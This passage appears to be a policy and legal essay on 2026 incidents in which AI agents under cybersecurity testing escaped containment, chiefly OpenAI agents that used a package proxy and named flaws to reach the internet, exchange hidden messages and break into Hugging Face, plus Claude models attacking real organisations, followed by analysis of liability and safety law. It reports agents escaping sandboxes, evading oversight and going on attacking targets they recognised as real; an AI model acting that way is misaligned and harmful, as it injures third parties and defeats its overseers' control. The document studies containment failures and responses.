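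The packages came through Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Programmers install packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, from public online registries. Artifactory fetches packages from those registries, keeps copies and passes them on. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it used Artifactory so that the containers holding its agents would not have to contact the registries directly.

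The agents could therefore reach Artifactory, and Artifactory could reach the internet. The isolation held only as long as Artifactory fetched packages and nothing else. OpenAI later said that the models had no "direct Internet access", which was accurate but was little evidence of how well they were contained. Claude Cowork's filter had a similar weakness, since it allowed access to one destination that could do more than Anthropic had intended.

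OpenAI also gave many of its workloads the same Artifactory password. It meant to keep agents working on separate tasks apart, but with the shared password they could all write to the same place and read what the others had written.

### What JFrog had promised

JFrog sells Artifactory as a place to store and distribute software. It promises roughly what other software vendors promise. It publishes security advisories, assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its products, and releases fixed versions. Neither its advisory page nor its blog post about the incident describes Artifactory as a barrier that keeps hostile code inside a network.

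An ordinary customer wouldn't need such a promise, because in most companies the people and programs that use Artifactory are authorized to do so, and many have internet access anyway. OpenAI used Artifactory as a security boundary by placing it at the only opening in a closed environment and letting models trained to find software flaws connect to it. Artifactory would not have qualified under Microsoft's rule, which counts a component as a boundary only if its vendor has named it as one.

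### From the first signs to the intrusion

OpenAI had several chances to stop before its agents reached Hugging Face. The dates come from its two August accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file | It describes no response |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access |
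| 26 June | Agents in a cybersecurity test gained administrator control of Artifactory | It did not discover this until 5 July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed under the agents' activity | Staff found the takeover and took Artifactory offline |
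| 6 July | A rebuilt Artifactory came online | OpenAI reported the flaw behind the takeover to JFrog |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | It did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | It did not notice |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual use of Artifactory's access rights | OpenAI began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
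| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files | It connected the two incidents and told Hugging Face |

The decision on 27 June to let the test continue is the hardest to defend, because staff had already worked out that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't explain the decision. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, so staff may have thought that scanning a network was part of the test. A lab that runs this kind of test needs to decide in advance which behaviour is part of the test and which means that the agents have escaped.

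The restart on 7 July was a more ordinary mistake. OpenAI removed the shared password, blocked the route the agents had used, and restricted what they could ask Artifactory to do, much as a vendor would repair a flaw in its product. But it kept the design in which any similar flaw would open the environment, and the rebuilt Artifactory had been running for less than two days when agents got through it again by other means.

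The people who handled the July incident also lacked information that others in the company had. According to OpenAI, the message exchange and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detection and response. If they had known that agents had been reaching the internet since May, they might have seen the takeover as part of a pattern.

Rebuilding Artifactory deleted the agents' messages but could not undo what the models had learned. OpenAI had trained the main model involved, an internal research model it never meant to release, while agents were already using Artifactory to communicate and reach the internet. After the rebuild, the model could still rediscover the idea, and within days its agents had set up a new way to leave messages.

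Some controls worked. On 9 July an agent escaped its container and took control of the virtual machine around it. OpenAI's network controls blocked its attempt to connect to the internet, but it got out through Artifactory, the exception those controls allowed.

The tests made agents more likely to look outside the environment. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that the agents discussed in their messages. Agents that couldn't solve a task often looked for the answer elsewhere, which is why they became interested in Hugging Face.

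They eventually ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

### Who could confirm the account

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in, but it didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It later reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

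Hugging Face can confirm what happened on its own systems, but only OpenAI can report what its staff saw in May, what they advised on 27 June and why they restarted the tests. OpenAI did not mention any of this in its 21 July post or in the updates it added that month. Anyone who read only that post would have thought that one unknown flaw had defeated a sound design.

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to investigate, but they reviewed the models' behaviour rather than the decisions of OpenAI's staff. The August admissions are believable mainly because they make OpenAI look bad. That gives little reason to trust the next lab's account, since a lab could probably leave out such details without anyone finding out.

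### A wall with medium-severity flaws

On 27 July, JFrog published advisories for 13 flaws in Artifactory. Four of them could make Artifactory send requests that it should have refused, and JFrog rated all four Medium. INCIBE's vulnerability database gives three of the four a score of 6.5 out of 10: *CVE-2026-65618* (2026), *CVE-2026-65924* (2026) and *CVE-2026-65925* (2026).

These ratings make sense for an ordinary customer. An employee who can already browse the web gains little by getting Artifactory to fetch a page, though the flaw might expose some of the company's internal services. In OpenAI's environment, the same ability opened a closed test to the web. A published score reflects how a product is normally used, which is also why Sarai warned that runc's score would be too low for Docker.

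Another flaw, described in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026), let a user write data to the wrong place in Artifactory's store of containers. The CVSS formula gives it a score of 5.3, based on the assumptions that the attack is difficult, that it can seriously corrupt data but can't expose data or block access to it, and that the damage stays within Artifactory.

CVSS also lets customers recalculate a score for their own systems. If a lab decides that keeping data intact is especially important and that damage would spread beyond Artifactory, those two changes give a score of 8.4, which counts as High. Only the lab can make this correction, because nobody else knows how much it depends on Artifactory.

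It is less certain that a medium-severity flaw let the agents out. OpenAI's technical report identifies only two flaws by CVE number, and the agents used both against OpenAI's own systems:

- **CVE-2026-66384**, the Artifactory flaw that scored 5.3. Agents used it to replace trusted software in Artifactory's store, though OpenAI found no sign that any other workload ran the replacement.
- **CVE-2026-53362**, a flaw in the Linux kernel. On 19 July agents used it to get from Artifactory's container to the machine underneath.

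According to OpenAI, neither contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion. Two days after the advisories came out, ToolsLib (2026) noted that JFrog had not said which of its July flaws the agents used. But OpenAI's account of the June takeover fits the description of CVE-2026-65616, and its account of a second takeover on 13 July fits that of CVE-2026-65617. JFrog rated both flaws as High. Another flaw in the July group scored 8.8, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-66014* (2026).

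The flaw that gave the agents internet access in July most resembles the four flaws rated Medium. But in August JFrog rated one flaw of the same general type High and another Low. The agents probably got through the outer boundary using a flaw that most customers would not have hurried to fix, though neither company has confirmed this.

The kernel flaw, by contrast, was already public, and so was a working attack, but OpenAI's machine still ran a vulnerable version of Linux. Artifactory's container shared that kernel with the machine it ran on, which is the weakness that led Microsoft and AWS to reject containers as a security boundary.

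The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, whatever their score. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws*, reported that CISA had added both numbered flaws in late August. As a result of an escape in one lab's private test, every federal agency had to fix the kernel flaw by 30 August and the Artifactory flaw by 10 September.

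### Whether fast repair is enough

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) calls the speed of repair "the leading security factor". It says OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, but doesn't specify which event. JFrog patches the copies of Artifactory it hosts in the cloud for customers, but those who host their own copy, as OpenAI did, have to install the update themselves.

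On 28 August JFrog disclosed a critical flaw that could give a stranger administrator rights over Artifactory. SecurityWeek reported that attackers began using it within days. CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). Customers who updated at once were much safer than those who waited a week.

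Fast repair helped OpenAI's containment much less. OpenAI blocked the June flaw before reporting it to JFrog, but its agents were back on the internet two days after the report. A vendor that first learns of each flaw from an escape cannot fix flaws any faster than that.

There were also more such flaws than the public record suggested. JFrog's advisory page lists 43 Artifactory flaws published between 27 July and 28 August 2026, but only one from the previous 23 months. People and models had started looking harder; Artifactory is unlikely to have become that much worse in a month. A lab that checked the page in June would have found a nearly clean recent record, and could have concluded that the product was secure when few people had been looking for flaws.

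JFrog also told customers to assume that agents will find and use anything they can reach. This advice suits containment better. A lab that takes it seriously will try to leave less within reach rather than rely on quick repairs.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI adopted that approach. From 20 July it required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a small virtual machine, at first with no outgoing network access. It blocked Artifactory and then removed it from that environment.

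Its longer-term design applies the strictest rules to code that is high-risk or untrusted:

- The code has to run in a virtual machine.
- One set of network controls surrounds the virtual machine, and a second, independent set protects the wider group of computers.
- The code may not reach the internet even through another service, except for a service that supplies stored copies of web pages to workloads that need them.
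- Neither the code nor a service that it has taken over should be able to change these network rules.

The third rule addresses the main fault in the old design. The second layer of network controls is meant to hold even if the agents take over a supporting service. The exception for stored web pages needs care because agents also misused an earlier service of this kind in May.

OpenAI now also monitors the written reasoning and actions of models that use tools, in training runs and tests involving models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. The most serious alerts, including violations of a "critical security boundary", page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building tools to stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

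OpenAI says that it will stop what is happening inside a broken boundary, whereas Microsoft says that it intends to repair the boundary. Stopping is more useful for a lab because a model that has found one way out may be looking for another. OpenAI's new rule might also have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. Staff knew on 27 June that the alert was real, so the rule would have required them to stop the test if the alert counted as serious enough.

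That condition depends on which boundaries OpenAI counts as critical. Its public accounts don't list them, so outsiders can't tell whether it has kept the rule. When it published the technical report, OpenAI was still working out which behaviour staff must escalate and who may approve a restart.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents described their intentions openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident and improving its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour, and the next model to escape may behave differently.

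### An internet connection left on by mistake

On 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations, beginning in April.

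Irregular, a company that builds and helps run cybersecurity tests for AI labs, supplied the tests in all three incidents. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. The connection was on because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, so the models had not broken out of anything.

The false claim probably made matters worse. Claude had been told to attack a fictional company and that nothing real was within reach, so it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. In one test, the fictional company's name matched a real website. Claude Mythos 5 at first reasoned correctly that its plan would be an attack if the internet was real, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The false claim doesn't explain every case, because Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and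 continued anyway. An internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

Nobody noticed the break-ins for up to three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected them. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the incidents might never have become known.

OpenAI's models had the same problem in Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that Irregular had told it six days earlier about a model that attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. The model had again been told there was no internet access, but one wrong setting had made that claim false for two competing labs at the same time. Irregular paused the tests, added safeguards and began work on a paper about containing such tests safely.

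Anthropic later searched a much larger set of records, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. It now counts four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner and all caused by misconfiguration, and it found no others as serious. Most of the evidence still comes from Anthropic, although it has been arranging for METR to conduct an independent review.

Anthropic described its responsibility somewhat differently as the summer went on. In July it said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it wrote that its internal security had not contributed to the incidents, because they took place in another company's environment. But it also admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of that environment, and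 had chosen to trust that layer without checking it.

Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to certain practices. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and the tester has to verify this before every evaluation. The tester should first have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, and should confirm that each task has a solution. OpenAI's 198 unsolved tasks show why that last check matters. Anthropic also wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first wording still applies if somebody has left the connection on.

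Anthropic also examined its own environments and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox to reach outside systems, but it found several misconfigurations that models had used. It has since moved its riskier internal tests to stronger isolation and added a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen.

### Internet access given on purpose

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem, because it intentionally gave its agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions" to find out what they could do for a real attacker. Its agents had to break into a simulated network and could download tools from the internet.

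The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain what the agents could do on the open internet. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's finding of 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts between 25 and 28 July. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that these occurred in 10 of the attempts and that Mythos 5 was responsible for most of them. AISI knows of no real harm from these actions.

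No software had failed, since nothing was in place to stop the agents from contacting outsiders. AISI had not intended them to do so, but its instructions only partly prohibited it. The agents had been running for three days when AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. The team contained the activity within about an hour, far faster than OpenAI had nine days earlier.

| Environment | What should have kept the models in | What went wrong | Who noticed |
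|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | Isolated machines, network controls and Artifactory | Agents broke through Artifactory | Hugging Face saw the intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its own test |
| Irregular's | The absence of an internet connection | Somebody had left the connection on | Anthropic, while reviewing old records |
| AISI's | Instructions about what to attack | Some agents went beyond them | AISI's security team |

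A promise to repair flaws would have covered only the first of these cases, in which JFrog fixed Artifactory and protected its other customers too. Irregular's environment had no flaw for a vendor to fix, and a lab can prevent that kind of incident only by checking the connection before it starts a test. AISI would have had to restrict the internet access that made its test realistic, or watch agents closely enough to stop one in time.

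Anyone can look up the flaws in Artifactory and Linux by their CVE numbers, but a wrong setting in a private test normally gets no number. OpenAI learned of the wrong setting at Irregular two days after Anthropic reported its findings to Irregular.

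## Who is liable when an isolation mechanism fails

A vendor's promise to repair a boundary doesn't oblige it to compensate anyone when the boundary fails, so a claim for compensation has to rest on a contract or the general law. Calling a mechanism best-effort usually helps the vendor defend against claims from its own customers, but helps less against claims from people who have no contract with it. Calling the mechanism a boundary adds little legal risk unless the vendor also makes a specific claim about it that turns out to be false.

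Suppose a lab tests a model's hacking ability in a sandbox whose only opening is a proxy that fetches software packages from the internet. The proxy's vendor sells it for ordinary office use and has never called it a security boundary. The model gets out through a flaw in the proxy and breaks into an online pharmacy, which has no contract with the lab or the vendor. It copies customer records and corrupts the order database. The pharmacy spends $250,000 on investigation and repairs and loses $600,000 in sales while its site is down. Ana, a customer, gets her heart medicine late and ends up in hospital.

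This resembles the Hugging Face intrusion, except for the corrupted database and Ana's illness. The lawsuits over that intrusion began only in September 2026, and no court has yet decided who is liable.

### What the customer agreed to

In its US licence for Windows 11, Microsoft warrants that the software will work substantially as described in the materials that come with it. If it doesn't, the customer can get a repair, a replacement or a refund. The customer gives up other damages "under any theory", and if a court awards some anyway, the licence caps them at the price of the software. In its terms of use from December 2024, OpenAI offers its services "as is" and limits its total liability to $100 or a year's payments, whichever is greater.

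If Ben's game read Ana's letters through a flaw in a declared boundary, her claim against Microsoft would be hardly stronger than if Microsoft had called the mechanism best-effort, because Microsoft has said only that it intends to repair such flaws.

A large customer can negotiate better terms. The lab could ask the vendor to warrant that the proxy will pass only package downloads. The vendor would then owe damages, up to an agreed cap, if the proxy passed other traffic.

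Courts don't enforce every contractual cap on liability. In California, a company can't use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud or deliberate harm, and generally can't do so for gross negligence, which means an extreme departure from ordinary care. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta Air Lines proceed with a gross negligence claim against the security company CrowdStrike over a faulty update that had grounded thousands of flights, even though their contract limited damages. The judge did not decide whether CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent.

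The pharmacy never accepted anyone's terms, so no liability cap binds it. But it also has no contractual promise to enforce, so it has to rely on duties that the law imposes on everyone.

### Negligence and the label on the component

To win a negligence claim against the lab, the pharmacy would have to show that the lab owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a loss of a kind that the law compensates.

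Liability depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable. The *Independent Tribune* article *When AI goes rogue* points out that foreseeability becomes easier to argue as such break-ins become more frequent. A lab that reduces a model's refusals and tells it to attack computers would struggle to argue that an attack on a computer was unforeseeable, but it could still argue that it had no reason to expect the model to escape.

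The vendors' declarations matter here, though they don't bind the pharmacy. Microsoft and AWS have both said publicly that ordinary containers are not a security boundary, so a lab that relied on one to hold a hostile model would struggle to explain why it ignored them. If the lab had used a component that its vendor had declared a boundary, it could more easily show that it chose carefully. A best-effort label can therefore protect the vendor and expose the company that builds on its product. In the example, the vendor had said nothing, and the lab would have to explain why it relied on the proxy as a security boundary without asking.

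The lab might argue that its competitors do the same. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by arguing that it targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab". Common practice is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tugs carried them. The court reasoned that the whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. Checking that a test environment has no route to the internet is also cheap compared with training a model.

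The vendor could argue more convincingly that it had no reason to expect anyone to use an office product to contain a model trained to find software flaws, and that the lab's choice was the real cause of the harm. This defence would be weaker if the vendor knew how the lab was using the proxy or advertised it to AI labs.

Even if the pharmacy proves carelessness, it may not recover its losses. US courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't follow from an injury or damage to the claimant's property. In 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled that local businesses couldn't recover income they lost when a months-long gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents away. The pharmacy could answer that the model broke into the pharmacy's own systems, whereas the gas company never touched those businesses' property. Courts haven't settled whether a corrupted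 database counts as damaged property. This rule doesn't affect Ana's claim, because her illness is a physical injury.

Some activities, such as blasting with explosives, make the operator liable for physical harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. No court has decided whether testing a model's hacking ability is one of them. If it were, Ana wouldn't need to prove that the lab was careless, and the label on the proxy would matter much less to her claim against the lab.

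### An intrusion that nobody intended

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into computers and lets victims sue for some of their losses, including the cost of investigating. According to the US law firm Alston & Bird (2026), a person who knowingly did what the model did would have committed a crime under the act. But the act requires intent, and Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face.

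Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that one provision of the act requires only recklessness. They say a lab could violate it by switching off a model's safeguards, telling the model to exploit software flaws and leaving it some connection to the internet. However, the provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage", so the access must still be intentional.

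The two precedents they cite share a weakness because both involve deliberate access to other people's systems, while the lab in the example meant its model to attack only test machines. Robert Morris meant his self-copying program to enter other people's computers, and it spread across university, government and military machines in 1988. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though he didn't mean to cause damage. In 2021 a court let a car owner sue Porsche over unintended damage from a remote update that the company had deliberately sent. The pharmacy would have a much stronger case if it could show that the lab's staff learned the model was attacking outsiders and let it continue.

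The vendor has little to fear from this law. The act expressly rules out civil suits over the negligent design of software.

California has a similar law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes somebody else to access it. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI partly under this law. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (deliberately avoiding the truth), according to Lotz (2026), *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let its test continue could be relevant to this allegation, although the agents did not reach Hugging Face until two weeks later.

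LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026. As Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains, a company that developed or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The claimant still has to prove everything else, including knowledge if the law in question requires it, and the company may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly to blame. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

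The gap may be wider in Britain. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether it should be an offence to release such a system negligently or recklessly, conduct that the Computer Misuse Act 1990 doesn't clearly cover. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

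Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record, before each test with reduced safeguards, the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved the test. This record can help rebut a charge of recklessness. It would also be an internal declaration of the company's security boundaries, and a claimant could use it to show that the company knew which boundary was weak.

### When a security claim is a deception

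The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, even if the company didn't intend to mislead them. In 2020 it accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption, which only the participants in a call can decrypt, while keeping keys that would have let Zoom access the calls' contents. Zoom, which settled the case, had used a technical term with a fairly definite meaning, much as a vendor does when it calls something a security boundary.

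The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, took a similar case much further in court when it sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. Russian intelligence had hidden a weakness in SolarWinds software that many companies and US agencies used to manage their networks. The SEC sued over what the company and Brown had said about its security before and after the attack. The judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 (Downes, Friedlander and colleagues, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds*).

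| What the SEC challenged | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The "Security Statement" on the company's website | Could go to trial | It made specific claims about access and passwords, which the company allegedly knew were false |
| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts | Dismissed | They were too general for an investor to rely on |
| Risk warnings to investors | Dismissed | They described the danger "in stark and dire terms" |
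| First reports of the attack | Dismissed | They conveyed how bad the news was, days after the company had learned it |
| Weak security as a failure of accounting controls | Dismissed | That law covers only financial accounting |
| Failure to pass two incidents up to senior managers | Dismissed | Two errors did not prove that the system was defective |

The Security Statement described strict limits on employees' access, but according to the SEC, SolarWinds gave out administrator rights almost indiscriminately. The statement also described a password policy, but a researcher had warned the company that the password to one of its servers, "solarwinds123", was public. SolarWinds objected that it had written the statement for customers rather than investors. The judge replied that false statements on a public website can support a fraud claim whoever they are meant for.

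No court decided whether the statement was false, because at that stage the judge had to assume the SEC's allegations were true. SolarWinds and Brown asked for judgment in their favour in April 2025 and reached a preliminary settlement that summer, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation*. On 20 November the SEC dropped the case for good. Neither side paid the other's costs, and the defendants admitted nothing. The SEC wrote in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that the decision was an exercise of its discretion and did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

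The rulings are still a useful guide to which containment claims are risky. A lab's claim that its environment is "highly isolated" is probably too vague for anyone to rely on, while a claim that its models can use the network only to install packages is factual and can be checked. Microsoft's criteria are safer for Microsoft than either claim because they describe goals and intentions. To prove them false, a claimant would have to show that Microsoft never meant to repair the flaws it said it would. Companies therefore have an incentive to make vague claims, which are the least useful to customers.

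California is testing how far deception law applies to an AI lab's internal safety practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to hold them. California calls these statements misleading because OpenAI allegedly broke its own policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI's post of 21 July can't be the main evidence, since it described the isolation and announced its failure at the same time. The state will need earlier statements, and its case will depend partly on their exact wording.

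California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state wants court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law. That would be $200,000 per defendant if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, but the total could be far higher if it counted each misleading message that reached the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of medical implants, at $1,250 per violation.

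California's second claim argues that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights the whole community shares, regardless of what OpenAI promised. The state asks the court to make OpenAI end the nuisance. Four advocacy groups have also sued five companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The groups want an injunction over attacks and similar incidents in which models acted without human control.

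None of this would pay for the pharmacy's repairs. Civil penalties go to the government. Private claimants can use the Unfair Competition Law to stop a practice or get back money the defendant took from them, but not to recover damages. The pharmacy would also struggle to claim that the lab deceived it, because it probably never read anything the lab wrote about its sandbox.

### Defective software in the European Union

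Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

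Under the directive, software counts as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so volunteers who maintain a container tool would not be liable. A company that builds the tool into a commercial product could be liable for the tool's defects.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider, among other things:

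- how the manufacturer presented the product
- how people could reasonably be expected to use it
- the cybersecurity requirements that are relevant to its safety
- if its purpose is to prevent damage, whether it failed to do so

A vendor's declaration that a mechanism is a security boundary could matter more here than under any of the American rules. It raises the level of safety that people are entitled to expect, and arguably makes the mechanism a product whose purpose is to prevent damage. A best-effort label lowers expectations, but the test is what the public at large is entitled to expect, and a court may decide that this is more than the vendor promised. No court has yet applied the new test to a sandbox.

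The directive also limits two common defences. A manufacturer normally isn't liable for a defect that appeared only after it sold the product, but this defence fails if the product became unsafe because the manufacturer didn't supply a necessary security update it could have supplied. A vendor therefore takes a legal risk if it decides not to patch a flaw that can injure someone. A manufacturer also can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person, so liability caps in a software licence have no effect on these claims.

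But the directive covers only some victims and losses. Only natural persons can claim, though an insurer that has paid one can take over the claim. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work. They can't claim for purely financial loss or a breach of privacy alone. If Ben's game only copied Ana's letters, she would have no claim under the directive unless the leak made her ill, but if it deleted them, she could claim the cost of restoring them.

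If the pharmacy were in Germany, it would get nothing under the directive because it is a company. Ana could claim for her stay in hospital, but probably not from the lab, which had never put its experimental model on the European market. She could sue the vendor if it sold the proxy there. The vendor would argue that an office product isn't defective merely because it failed to contain a hacking model. If the court disagreed, the lab's share of the blame wouldn't reduce what the vendor owed Ana.

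### The duty to repair in the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, turns part of what Microsoft offers voluntarily into a legal duty. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. Under the adopted text, manufacturers have had to report certain flaws since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

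Manufacturers will then have to deal with vulnerabilities without delay, in proportion to the risk, and supply security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Once an update is available, they will have to publish a description of the flaw it repairs. The quiet fixes to UAC and Claude Code would be harder to defend under this rule. Companies that break these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

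The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and makes no exception for features that the manufacturer calls best-effort. Vendors can still argue that a particular bypass poses too little risk to need an urgent repair, but a regulator can now disagree. Microsoft treats hypervisors as a security boundary but not containers, whereas the act puts hypervisors and the software that runs containers in the same category of important products, for which an outside body normally has to assess compliance.

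The reporting duty applies when a manufacturer learns that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product. It has to warn the authorities within 24 hours, send details within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. But a flaw meets the definition only if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" exploited it without the system owner's permission. It is unclear whether an AI agent that leaves a test by accident is a malicious actor. If it isn't, the vendor in the example might have no duty to report the flaw in its proxy, even though the pharmacy would have suffered the same damage as if a criminal had exploited it.

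The lab's own sandbox falls outside the act as long as the lab doesn't sell it. But makers of coding agents sold in the EU will have to treat a flaw in the built-in sandbox like any other vulnerability.

The act doesn't give the pharmacy or Ana a right to compensation. It could still help Ana indirectly, because under the Product Liability Directive a court must presume a product is defective if it doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption.

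### Who ends up paying

The law is kindest to the person with the physical injury and hardest on the business that had to clean up.

| Loss | Negligence, in California | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | EU Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy's $250,000 for investigation and repairs | Uncertain | Yes, if the access was intentional | No |
| The pharmacy's $600,000 in lost sales | Doubtful | Yes, on the same condition | No |
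| Ana's stay in hospital | Yes, if the lab or vendor was careless and the harm foreseeable | Unclear | Yes, from the vendor, if the proxy was defective |
| The copying of Ana's records | Uncertain unless it leads to further harm | Doubtful | No, unless it makes her ill |

If the pharmacy or Ana wins against the lab, the lab will want the vendor to pay part of the damages. The lab did accept the vendor's licence, so a cap on damages could apply to its claim. Unless the lab negotiated better terms before the test, it may have to bear most of the loss, even though the flaw was in the vendor's product.

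## What AI safety laws require labs to promise and report

Liability law decides who pays after a loss. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have also passed AI safety laws that apply earlier. These require companies that train the most capable models to describe their safety measures and report serious failures. A containment law could require a lab to state how it contains a model and to report when the model escapes. California's law doesn't clearly require either, and the EU's comes closer.

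### What California makes a lab write down

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

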